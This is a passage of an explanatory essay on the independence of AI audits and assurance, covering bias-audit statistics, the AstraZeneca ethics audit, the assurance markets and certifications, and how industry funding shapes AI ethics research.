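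The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends heavily on which applicants the auditor counts together, for example when an employer uses the same software to screen applicants for two jobs.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Men's rate | Women's rate | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 180 of 300 | 20 of 50 | 60% | 40% | 0.67 (women) |
| Job 2 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 250 | 20% | 40% | 0.50 (men) |
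| Both jobs | 200 of 400 | 120 of 300 | 50% | 40% | 0.80 (women) |

An auditor who examines the jobs separately will report that the software fails twice, once against women and once against men. Pooling the applicants partly cancels out these opposite failures and gives a ratio of exactly 0.80, which passes, though it would have been 0.79 if the software had selected one woman fewer. Both audits use accurate data and calculate correctly, and their results differ only because of their scope.

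Pooling applicants is sometimes justified. If only five women apply for a job, a single decision moves their selection rate by 20 percentage points, and the ratio for that job means very little. The client can therefore give a respectable statistical reason for choosing the scope that suits it. A careful auditor would publish both the pooled and the separate ratios. New York City's rules, reproduced by American Legal Publishing, include a worked example in which a vendor pools applicants from several employers. The software selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.979. This ratio is reassuring about the software's average effect, but an individual employer could have a much worse one.

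An audit's result can also depend on the choice of test. The four-fifths rule does not depend on the number of applicants, whereas a significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. In the pooled example, the software selected 50% of 400 men and 40% of 300 women. The women's rate is four-fifths of the men's, so the software passes the four-fifths rule. But if it were equally likely to select men and women, a gap of ten percentage points or more would occur less than once in a hundred times, so it fails a common significance test.

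Auditors' smaller decisions can also change the outcome. NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from the city department that enforces the hiring law, lets an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In a pool of 5,000 applicants, an auditor could leave a group of 90 people out of the ratios. The statistical case for this is the same as for pooling, but the software may also have had the least data to learn from for these small minorities.

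Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to decide how many to interview. Holistic AI explains that the auditor of such a tool counts everyone who scores above the sample's median as a pass. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, meaning that men and women pass at the same rate. But if the top 20 scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview.

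### Ethics-based auditing at AstraZeneca

An ethics-based audit checks whether a company's conduct is consistent with a set of ethical principles, which may require more than the law does. It is broader than a bias audit, and an auditor can do it without testing a model. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed one such audit from the inside at the drug company AstraZeneca, which had about 76,000 employees.

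AstraZeneca's board published principles for the company's use of data and AI in November 2020. They said this use should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and "human-centric and socially beneficial". A year later the company hired a large professional services firm, which the study doesn't name, to find out how far AstraZeneca had put the principles into practice. The company's internal audit department coordinated the work, and the findings were meant for its own decision-makers.

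The audit took 14 weeks. The auditors reviewed the company's overall governance of AI, and then looked closely at selected projects. They interviewed managers and developers and read samples of their documents, but did not examine source code, datasets or the models' outputs. This surprised one participant, who said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" The auditors preferred open questions to a checklist. They asked, for example, what evidence staff could use to show that a system was fair, and the most productive moments came when auditors and staff argued over the answer.

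Mökander and Floridi observed the company for 12 months, before and during the audit. They joined online meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people, some of them more than once. Most of the difficulties they found are common when a very large company introduces a new policy.

The first problem was agreeing on what counted as AI. One manager insisted that their team did no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with long-established statistics. AstraZeneca dealt with this by listing examples. The rules covered an automated test that helped assign patients to different arms of a clinical trial, but not an ordinary statistical test. This was practical, but it did not produce a complete list of the company's AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to identify and select projects for close inspection.

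Systems from outside suppliers caused another difficulty. The principles called for robust and inclusive datasets, and the auditors could ask AstraZeneca's developers how they had collected their data. But neither the company nor the auditors could fully see what data a supplier had used. Mökander and Floridi warn that a company could avoid scrutiny by sending its most sensitive projects to outside partners.

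AstraZeneca had spent more than six months writing the principles and another year spreading them through the business, yet some employees still didn't know about the document that explained how to apply them. The approaching audit helped by prompting managers to discuss the principles with their teams. Departments also set up procedures so that they would have something to show the auditor. An audit can therefore change a company before the auditor reaches any conclusion, though one interviewee worried that colleagues were now working for the audit instead of trying "to do the right thing".

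The audit took about 2,000 person-hours, even though it was fairly light and involved no technical tests. In 2020 and 2021, the equivalent of about four full-time employees worked on implementing the company's AI governance.

Process audits require less access to secret data than code inspections do, and they can improve systems that the company has not built yet. But as Mökander and Floridi acknowledge, an audit with no technical element cannot verify what a self-learning system will do to people over time. Their study shows that a process audit is feasible in a big company, but it did not measure whether the audit changed the behaviour of any AI system.

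AstraZeneca also paid for Mökander's doctorate. In his thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander (2023) thanks the company for a fully funded studentship and explains that he got his access through an agreement between AstraZeneca and Oxford, which administered the money. He also thanks a member of the company's data office who co-wrote part of the thesis. The published study discloses the studentship and acknowledges that researchers in this position may feel pressure to produce the findings their sponsor wants.

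The study reports some findings unfavourable to AstraZeneca, including the missing inventory and the employees who hadn't heard of the rules, so the funding evidently did not suppress all criticism. However, most large companies would admit to these faults, and readers cannot know whether the researchers would have published something more damaging. The researchers' confidentiality agreement with the audit firm also keeps the firm unnamed, so readers cannot judge its record.

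### Judgement, report and follow-up

After the tests, the auditor decides what to conclude from the evidence. The client can influence this conclusion through the thresholds it chose earlier, by disputing a draft, or by withholding so much information that the auditor has nothing bad to report.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, offer a way to deal with withheld evidence. In their procedure, the auditor interviews everyone from the company's leaders to the people affected by the system, and collects its data, code and documents. The auditor then rates each stage of the system's life from "lagging" to "industry-leading", once for how the team worked and once for what the work produced. Finally, the whole system receives one of four grades:

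1. The auditor had inadequate access to perform the evaluation.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets baseline expectations, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
4. The system meets best practice.

The first grade is a good idea because it lets an auditor who has seen too little say so instead of awarding a hesitant pass. It also discourages the client from withholding information, at least if someone outside the company sees the grade.

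The researchers, who work at Carnegie Mellon University, tried the procedure on a private firm's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed 11 people and found that the firm's managers had pushed for the tagging tool partly to show that they were doing something with AI, and that its team had not properly consulted the staff meant to use it. But the researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance records or documentation, so they would presumably have had to give the lowest grade on their own scale. They present the pilots as early testing, not as proof that the procedure works.

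One of six experts consulted for the research couldn't "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. PwC, an accountancy firm that sells AI assurance, sponsored part of the research.

The auditor then writes a report, and the client usually decides who reads it. The auditors whom Schiff and colleagues interviewed nearly always wrote a technical report, almost entirely for readers inside the client company. One suggested writing a version for internal use and then editing it for the client's website. The edited version may leave out the main problem even if every sentence in it is accurate. Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City are an exception, because the employer has to publish a summary. According to NYC DCWP's *AEDT FAQ*, the summary must give the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, the number the auditor couldn't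 assign to a category, the selection rates and the impact ratios. Readers can use these figures to check the arithmetic, but not to separate applicants whom the auditor has pooled.

Follow-up was the weakest step of the audits described in the interviews. Many auditors had no set measure of whether an audit had succeeded, and some had not thought about the question before. Others considered an audit successful if it produced a finished report, reduced measured bias, or led the client to carry out their recommendations. One auditor said that several systems had gone out of use before anyone could audit them again, and that the field was changing so fast that the previous year's measurements were no longer useful. Clients can also avoid an unwelcome second assessment by not commissioning one.

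Schiff and colleagues concluded that most external audits did not yet meet the usual standards for independence, understanding of the client's controls, and open reporting. Several of the auditors they interviewed doubted that their own work was "true" auditing. The researchers see this as a stage in the field's development, and they credit auditors with building methods and persuading clients to keep better records. That was a reasonable view of a new field in 2022, but the interviews can't show whether the field later improved.

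### Audits of systems made from several parts

AstraZeneca's trouble with its suppliers is likely to become more common, because companies increasingly build products on general-purpose models they buy from other companies. A credit model might work well on its own but fail inside a bank's software because another program sends it monthly income when it was designed to use annual income. An auditor who tests only the model would miss this error.

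In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (August 2026), Davis, Martin and Moon searched for what they call system integration audits. These can cover the links between a system's components, between the system and its users, or between one AI system and another. The review began with 4,259 documents and kept 58.

Most of the 58 audits in the review lacked an external, independent auditor. Nearly three-quarters took an internal approach, and more than half did not clearly identify the auditor. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. In aerospace, audits of this kind require an outside auditor, a recognised standard and tests of the whole system. The review opens with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, as a warning that integration can fail even in an industry with these rules.

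The review is better evidence about the methods researchers had published by November 2024, when the searches were run, than about the audits companies were buying in 2026. About two-thirds of the documents proposed a way to audit but did not report an actual audit, so many of the documents that don't name an auditor are only proposals. The researchers also relied mainly on academic databases, which probably leave out a lot of commercial work.

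The need for access probably explains much of the reliance on insiders. Developers helped with 47% of the audits, often because they controlled the data and models, while only about a quarter of the documents discussed any role for outside suppliers. Even the university researchers who audited pymetrics examined only one product because they could not get the access they needed to others. Davis and colleagues argue that trade secrets need not prevent access. Medical device manufacturers have them too, but under an international audit programme their regulators still get full access to the systems under audit.

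## The case for paid assurance firms

Defenders of paid assurance accept that a client can influence its own audit, but they think paid firms still do more good than any realistic alternative, because companies act on advice they have asked for and show contractors things they would never show a critic. Fees also pay for far more work than grants do. And defenders argue that a firm selling credibility will lose its business if anyone catches it flattering clients.

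### Help with applying principles

By 2020 there were more than 160 published guidelines on building ethical AI, according to *Unveiling the commercial value of the responsible use of AI* (2021) by Digital Catapult, a British innovation centre. Digital Catapult thought businesses needed practical help applying them. It offered start-ups about a year of advice from an ethics committee chaired by Luciano Floridi, one of the researchers behind capAI.

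One of these start-ups was Loomi, a company of about ten people that made a virtual assistant for sorting emails and news. Its adviser told it to explain in plain English how it used people's data, to back up its marketing claims with evidence, and to review the ethics of the product every six months. Loomi added a "why am I seeing this?" feature and restricted its staff's access to the database. It also examined its training data more closely, which consisted of emails from about 150 people at Enron, and saw how poorly their corporate jargon represented how other people write.

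Loomi reported that its model's accuracy rose from 60–70% to 98%, that it gained customers, and that investors liked its answers to hard questions about data. Floridi concluded that delaying work on ethics was short-sighted even as a business decision. But these figures come from one company reporting on itself, and a start-up that rebuilds its product may well improve it without an ethicist. Loomi also received advice, not an audit, and the report mentions no fee. The case is stronger evidence that hands-on help changes products than that someone has to pay for that help.

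### Access for contractors

The argument about access is stronger. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members develop the most capable AI models. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out three jobs that an outside assessor can do for a developer:

- Confirmation: The assessor checks the developer's own work, for example by repeating the tests in which a model fell just short of a dangerous level of ability.
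- Robustness: The assessor uses methods of its own choosing, which can include trying to break the model's safeguards.
- Supplementation: The assessor lends the developer skills it lacks. A biosecurity specialist might help to design a test of whether a model could assist in making a weapon.

To repeat a test properly, an assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. Testing a model's underlying abilities may require a version with little safety training. A company would have good reason not to give that version to a hostile journalist, but it might give it to a contractor who has signed a confidentiality agreement and can keep it secure.

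The Forum's members still want to keep much of the control. Its report says assessors should get only the minimum information necessary, and their work complements a company's internal checks rather than replacing them. Developers decide when to bring assessors in and how deep the work should go. If a developer hired the same firm to design a test and later to confirm the result, the firm would be reviewing its own work.

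The UK government found that clients withhold information even from the assurance firms they hire, because they worry about commercial secrets, prioritise delivering the product, or don't realise how risky their systems are. Some also fear handing over more than the auditor needs. A secure computing environment could help by letting evaluators run tests without taking anything sensitive away. The government's AI Security Institute has piloted one with Anthropic and OpenMined, which makes privacy software.

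### Rules borrowed from accountancy

In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026), Shea Brown of BABL AI argues that paid auditors can earn trust by following existing rules, and recommends ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial accounts. The standard requires the auditor to be independent of whoever is responsible for the system, and to judge the system against criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. For example, "the credit model is fair" is too vague to audit under this standard, but "the approval rates of men and women differ by no more than five percentage points" is specific enough.

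The standard also requires auditors to state how sure they are. With reasonable assurance, the auditor gives a positive opinion that the model meets the criteria. With limited assurance, the auditor says only that they found nothing to suggest that it doesn't. A customer who knows the difference can tell how thorough the examination was.

The European Commission used ISAE 3000 as its benchmark for audits of the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act. BABL AI had lobbied for this and sells audits under the standard, so Brown has a commercial interest in its success. He acknowledges, however, that the first audits had problems. The big accountancy firms could check whether a platform had a procedure for managing risk, but there were hardly any agreed criteria for how its algorithms should behave, so each audit firm made up its own. Brown thinks the field should now work on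 those criteria instead of reinventing the rules on independence.

### The market for AI assurance

The UK government put the British market at more than 524 companies in 2024, with an estimated 12,500 staff. It also counts 161 UK-based assurance firms, but doesn't explain how the two figures relate. It values the market at £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is the value of what companies produce minus the cost of the goods and services they use to produce it. Revenue would be higher, but the government's roadmap has no official figure for it.

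These numbers support the argument that fees can pay for more work than grants. The government's fund for new assurance methods is worth £11 million, which is about 1% of the value that the market added in 2024, or £880 for each of the market's staff. Grants can also be slow. The government announced the fund in September 2025, and *One year on*, from techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, was still discussing what the fund should prioritise as it opened for applications.

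However, much of the £1.01 billion is unrelated to independent audits. The government itself describes third-party firms as a relatively small part of the market.

techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that investors now require evidence of assurance before investing, insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and procurement teams are starting to write AI governance into contracts. As a trade association, techUK would naturally welcome this demand, but its account fits what Brown has seen among buyers of hiring tools.

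The big accountancy firms are responding to the demand for AI assurance. PwC (2025) launched its Assurance for AI service in June 2025. KPMG offers formal assurance of AI systems against published standards, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*. Accountants also sell assessments of an AI system's risks and its effects on people, according to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* sets out the profession's pitch that accountants are already licensed and have to be independent in fact and in appearance. But Deloitte (2026) markets AI advice and assurance together, and a client that bought both for the same system would recreate the conflict of interest that Congress tried to fix after Enron.

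Audit firms seldom publish their prices. AstraZeneca's audit took about 2,000 person-hours, so at an assumed £150 an hour it would have cost about £300,000. A drug company can easily afford that, unlike a ten-person start-up. A bias audit that needs only a table of applicants should cost far less.

Forecasts of the market's size are much easier to find than prices, but they deserve little weight. The UK government says the British market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes the barriers to adopting AI. That would take growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) cites an estimate of $276 billion a year worldwide by 2030. Nobody has settled what counts as assurance, as the gap between 524 companies and 161 suggests, and a small change in the definition makes a huge difference to the forecast after a decade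 of compound growth. The people who quote these forecasts also tend to want investment or new rules. Even an accurate sales forecast wouldn't measure the quality of the audits.

### The AICPA and AIUC certificate

In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced a joint certificate with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The certificate is still being piloted, so it has no track record yet. Its full launch is expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

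The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) explains that the certificate combines two existing checks. In SOC 2, accountants examine a company's controls over its information systems. AIUC-1 is AIUC's own standard for the security, safety and reliability of agents. Using both makes sense because a well-run company can still sell an agent that leaks customers' data, and an agent that passes its tests may later become unsafe if nobody controls how staff modify it.

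Under AIUC-1, testers attack the agent every quarter, and auditors review the company's operational, legal and technical controls once a year, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that helped develop the standard. The quarterly tests improve on the ethics audits that Schiff and colleagues studied, where follow-up was weak.

AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while accredited firms gather evidence and write the reports. Sensiba, an accountancy firm, is provisionally accredited as an auditor. Schellman, another accountancy firm, takes enquiries about AIUC-1 and reports that the standard's consortium includes more than 60 security leaders from Fortune 500 companies. KPMG was the first of the four biggest accountancy firms to obtain a certificate for its own AI.

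AIUC has the most complicated position because it writes the standard, tests and certifies the agents, and sells insurance for them. A stricter test would mean fewer certificates and fewer insurance customers. Its founders reply that the insurance keeps them honest, since AIUC loses money if an agent it has certified causes damage.

### Whether reputation keeps auditors honest

Suppose an audit firm could earn £200,000 in future fees by flattering a client, and that the whole firm is worth £5 million. If exposure would destroy the firm, then flattery is a bad bet whenever the chance of exposure is above 4%:

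break-even chance of exposure = gain from flattery ÷ loss if exposed = £200,000 ÷ £5,000,000 = 4%

If exposure would cost the firm only a tenth of its value, the break-even chance rises to 40%. The reputation argument therefore depends on how likely exposure is and how harshly customers would react.

Arthur Andersen's collapse after Enron shows that the penalty for a bad audit can be as severe as defenders of paid assurance say, but the risk of that penalty didn't prevent the bad audit. A criminal conviction also helped bring the firm down, so its collapse is a poor test of what customers would have done on their own. And nobody can count the audit firms that behaved well because they feared the same fate.

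Reputation works only if buyers can tell a good audit from a bad one, and at present they mostly can't. The UK government says that the quality of what the market sells is "currently unclear", and that no organisation accredited by the national accreditation service issues the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance. It also cites a World Privacy Forum report, according to which up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. If each audit firm sets its own criteria, as in the platform audits, two favourable reports may be based on different tests, even though a customer is comparing them.

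Failures must also become public, and some kinds do so much more readily than others. If an AI agent deletes a company's records, the company will notice within hours and will want to know who certified the agent. But a woman wrongly rejected by a bank's credit model sees only her own refusal, not how the model treated similar men, and the audit report that might show this is probably confidential. Reputation is therefore likely to discipline security auditors better than fairness auditors.

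Even a well-informed client may not want an honest auditor. A vendor that needs a certificate to close a sale may prefer a lenient firm, and a reputation for leniency could win that firm business as long as the vendor's customers don't hear of it. Older industries, such as pollution inspection, offer more direct evidence on whether being paid by the client changes what auditors report.

### Insurers and business customers as a check

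Defenders can reply that insurers and large customers know enough to judge audits, even if the public doesn't. An insurer hears about failures that never reach the newspapers, because its clients have to report them to make a claim. It also covers many companies, so in time it can work out whether the agents one auditor approves cause more losses than those another approves. And because it loses money when it misjudges an audit, it has more reason than most readers to read the report carefully.

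This is a good argument for risks that lead to claims. Insurance will take time to work, though, because insurers in a new market have few claims to learn from. They also aim to charge enough for a risk, which doesn't always require reducing it. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of causing a £500,000 loss. The expected cost is £25,000, so an insurer that charges £40,000 can certify the agent, pay an occasional claim, and still make money. Insurers have even less reason to worry about harms that nobody claims for, such as a loan refused to someone who never finds out why.

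Large business customers can demand audits because they can refuse to buy. A bank can make an audit a condition of its contract with the vendor of a credit model, choose the criteria, and have its own specialists read the results. Soder and Oueslati point out that car manufacturers have enough leverage to demand extensive certification from their suppliers. But European start-ups that build products on general-purpose AI models lack this leverage, because the big technology companies usually offer them "take it or leave it" terms. Partly for this reason, Soder and Oueslati wanted the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, to require outside assessments by default.

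A small company could benefit from a large customer's demands if both use the same model and the vendor shares the audit report with everyone. If the report stays confidential, the small company has to trust that somebody else read it properly. Customers also put their own interests first. A bank wants a model that predicts who will repay and doesn't expose it to lawsuits, and it may not look hard for a bias that costs it nothing. Applicants rejected by the model have no contract with the vendor, auditor or insurer, and no say in what any of them checks.

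## The case that industry money bends ethics research

An auditor can test a credit model for bias because academics spent years working out how to measure bias. Technology companies pay for much of that research, and critics think this lets them influence which harms anyone knows how to look for, long before an auditor and a client agree on the scope of an audit.

Most of these critics believe that the academics who take industry money are honest, and few allege bribery, but they think the money changes the field anyway. Companies can affect which questions get funding, who sees the data, what people may publish and whose careers advance. Some researchers keep quiet without being asked, and a company can gain credibility just from having a university's name beside its own.

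### The comparison with tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies with cigarette makers. In 1954, when scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer and demand was falling, tobacco companies took out a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those protecting public health. They also set up a council to fund independent research, which by 1986 had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this research was good science, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco. The people who chose the projects, often lawyers, turned down proposals that called smoking dangerous and welcomed ones that might attribute lung cancer to something else, such as keeping pet birds.

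The Abdallas see a similar pattern in technology companies' funding of universities after public opinion turned against the companies in the late 2010s. They don't claim that the companies meant to corrupt anyone. The tobacco companies' motives came out only because lawsuits exposed their internal documents, and nobody has a comparable archive for Google or Facebook. The Abdallas also admit that they chose the tobacco comparison partly for the gut reaction it provokes, because colleagues who read early drafts couldn't see how funding might sway research. That reaction isn't evidence of influence, so their case has to rest on what they counted.

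The researchers searched the public CVs and websites of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for money from 14 large technology companies. Of these professors, 49 had published at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015. The table covers only professors whose websites gave enough information.

| | All computer science | AI | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants or awards from the companies | 77 of 149 (52%) | 48 of 83 (58%) | 19 of 33 (58%) |
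| Any financial tie, including past jobs and student funding | 125 of 148 (84%) | 75 of 85 (88%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 97% figure excludes 16 of the 49 ethics researchers because their funding was unknown. If none of the 16 had an industry tie, the share would be 65%. The figure also includes ties from any point in a career, so a summer internship fifteen years ago is enough. Mohamed Abdalla, who once interned at Google, would also count.

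The table also shows that ethics researchers were no more likely than other AI researchers to have received a grant or award. The companies evidently fund AI research heavily, but these numbers don't suggest that they single out ethicists. Ethicists still have a conflict of interest, because they may have to criticise the donor, which computer vision specialists usually don't have to do.

### Which questions get asked

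If a bank's credit model approves fewer women than men, the model's vendor could use research on narrowing the gap directly in its product, but would have little reason to pay for research on whether banks should score people this way at all. In *Power Aware Ethics of AI Manifesto*, Mühlhoff (2025) complains that work on bias and fairness amounts to "bug-fixing services to the industry" unless it confronts the economic interests behind the systems.

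A company can shift a field's findings by funding researchers whose methods and views already suit it, then leaving them alone. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial selection". Suppose 100 researchers study a product and each publishes one paper a year. Half use methods that tend to find harm, and half use methods that don't. The company gives grants to 20 people in the second group, and each can now publish three papers a year. The first group's share of papers falls from 50% to 36% (50 of 140), although nobody has changed their mind or hidden a result.

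Companies can also fund research into causes of a problem other than their own products. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to a Facebook study which argued that users were more responsible than the algorithm for political polarisation, and to work that Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted on nudging users not to share falsehoods. The findings may be sound, but if most of the money goes to studying users, people will know much less about the design of the platforms.

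The topics that suit companies can change. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems such as bias in systems already in use. This trend fits poorly with the complaint that companies favour bias research because bias looks fixable, but it fits the broader complaint that they would rather study a model before launch than study how it affects people afterwards. However, the companies may have shifted their focus because more capable models made alignment more urgent.

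### Who controls the data and the paper

Outside researchers who study a platform usually need the platform's data. Those who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Meta (Facebook's parent company), waited almost two years for it. They had already published several papers when the data turned out to lack nearly half of the users whose political preferences Meta had identified. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no sign that this was deliberate, but the researchers had no other data to check Meta's against.

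A later project with Meta studied the 2020 US election. The academics preregistered their studies, publishing their plans in advance so that nobody could quietly drop an awkward result. But during the study, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content on its platforms, and it did not tell the public. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while somebody measures its pollution. The comparison is a little unfair, since Meta had good reasons to suppress harmful content during an election, but the measures still made the results a poor guide to ordinary times.

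The same project shows how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of statistical test. Withdrawing from Meta's platform appeared to cut votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015, below the usual limit of 0.05. The researchers then adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested, which raised the p-value to 0.076, and they reported no significant effect. Yet in its own research on well-being, Meta had accepted benefits at a limit of 0.1. The adjustment is good practice, so the lenient test of benefits needs defending. A reader who saw only the two conclusions would think the evidence was stronger for benefits than for political effects.

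A shortage of computing power creates a similar dependence. Whittaker (2021), in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, argues that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power that a few companies own. Academics who turn down these companies' grants may still need their computers. Whittaker compares the companies' dominance of research to the military's past dominance, and thinks it puts critics inside and outside universities in a "treacherous position".

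Companies have the most control over their own employees. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote a paper with colleagues about large language models, which Google was using on almost every English search. It warned of racial, gender and Western biases in the models and of the carbon emissions from building them. According to Fast Company's *Timnit Gebru's ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics*, Google wanted her to retract the paper or remove Google employees' names from it, and she refused. She left that December. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

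Google failed to suppress the paper, which came out the following year at FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. But Gebru's departure probably made other employees more careful. The case is weaker evidence about universities, because Google can't order a professor with a Google grant to withdraw a paper. Google has more influence over professors who write with its staff. The Abdallas cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its public relations team on certain topics.

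### Careers and self-censorship

Fast Company describes how companies attract leading researchers to their laboratories with prestige, computing power, in-house data and high pay. Industry also affects the careers of researchers who stay in universities. The two academics who led the 2020 election project already had ties to Meta, and they could choose only colleagues who had worked with Social Science One. All the participants gained access to data that their rivals couldn't get. Large datasets help researchers publish in top journals, and those who do often become editors and reviewers. The project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission".

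Self-censorship is much harder to study because it leaves no record. Williams (2019), in *Will a £6m Facebook grant compromise the independence*, reports that academics quite often refuse to comment to journalists because the issue concerns a company that funds them. He also recalls a Google-funded think tank in Washington that dropped a team of researchers in 2017, after a senior member of the team published a post praising the EU for fining Google. The post had allegedly angered Eric Schmidt, then a senior figure at Google. One episode like this can make many people cautious about what they write.

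Industry influence was a major theme when Laufer and colleagues surveyed 60 authors, reviewers and organisers of the FAccT conference for *Four Years of FAccT* (2022). One respondent said that some questions "are not asked or are difficult to ask" in industrial research. The respondents know the field well, but their answers don't show how many questions have gone unasked.

### Lending a university's name

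In January 2019 Facebook promised $7.5 million over five years for a new institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich. The terms protected the institute's independence fairly well. Facebook said the institute would not have to report to the company on its choice of topics or its publications, and could look for other funders. The university said Facebook would not sit on any advisory board. But a Facebook director wrote that the company looked forward to offering "an industry perspective on academic research proposals". The university replied that its researchers could ignore the advice.

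The institute opened later that year. Julia Powles, a legal scholar, told Williams that some of the hardest ethical problems in AI were Facebook's own, and that funding research that helped insulate its business model was "smart strategy". The funding terms ruled out direct control about as well as terms can, but they did much less to prevent dependence, because one donor was supplying an average of $1.5 million a year and had pledged only five years of funding. Its staff knew from the start that by about 2024 the institute would need either a new source of money or more from Facebook.

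Facebook could gain from the arrangement without influencing any papers. *Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022) explains this by treating ethics as a commodity. A company in trouble needs credibility, which it can't get by praising its own conduct. University researchers have credibility because they are independent. The company therefore funds them, hires them or sponsors their conferences. In return it looks responsible, while the university gets money and a record of "impact", and the researchers get the means to work.

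Phan and colleagues add that this trade lasts only while the ethics work has little effect on the business, and cite Gebru's treatment as an example of what happens otherwise. This part of the theory is hard to test because it can explain both a company keeping its critics (they were harmless) and a company getting rid of them (they were a threat).

Parviainen reports in *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics* that in 2023 a company could sponsor the FAccT conference for $75,000, in return for thanks in the opening and closing remarks and its logo at the venue. Young, Katell and Krafft object in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (2022) that the companies behind some of the field's biggest ethical problems also pay the salaries of many of the organisers. They want the conference to disclose interests more fully, as medicine does, make room for activists and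 people whom algorithms have harmed, and encourage open conflict instead of a comfortable consensus.

They also show how a company can use a university's reputation. When Jack Dorsey ran Twitter, he cited research from an MIT laboratory and the organisation Cortico to Congress as if it were independent evidence, although Twitter had been working closely with both.

### How common the ties are

Estimates of industry ties depend heavily on what counts as a tie. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) uses funding acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year of data. Public or non-profit bodies funded about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten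 and Kleinberg, 2025) uses authors' workplaces instead. Of 58,687 papers on language processing, almost 28% had at least one author from industry, and in 2024 the share was more than a third.

Neither count is specific to ethics research, and an author who lists Google as her affiliation has disclosed the tie. The better evidence on hidden ties comes from a study of social media research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) took 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals and searched public records for any author who had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, taken their money or collaborated with their staff within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover.

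They found such ties for 49% of the articles, but a reader could have learned of a tie from only 20% of them. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Much of this nondisclosure is probably thoughtless, since the most common tie was past collaboration and many academics don't think of a former co-author as a competing interest, but it leaves readers as uninformed as deliberate concealment would.

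The ties were also very concentrated. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had one, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more of these articles almost always had a tie. Ties were also present for 34% of the 80 academics who edited the articles and about 30% of the 82 reviewers the journals named. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that only one article in five had no industry tie among its authors, editors and reviewers. This estimate is much less certain than the 49% because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the named ones.

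Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave. The critics would predict this if companies prefer research that blames users. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether company money changed what researchers studied or went to people already studying those topics. It's also unclear whether ties make researchers prominent or prominent researchers attract ties.

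The true number of ties could well be higher. When the team checked editors' CVs, they found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company funded an editor. But outsiders can't easily check the study, because the team withheld its data to avoid identifying individuals.

### What the defenders say

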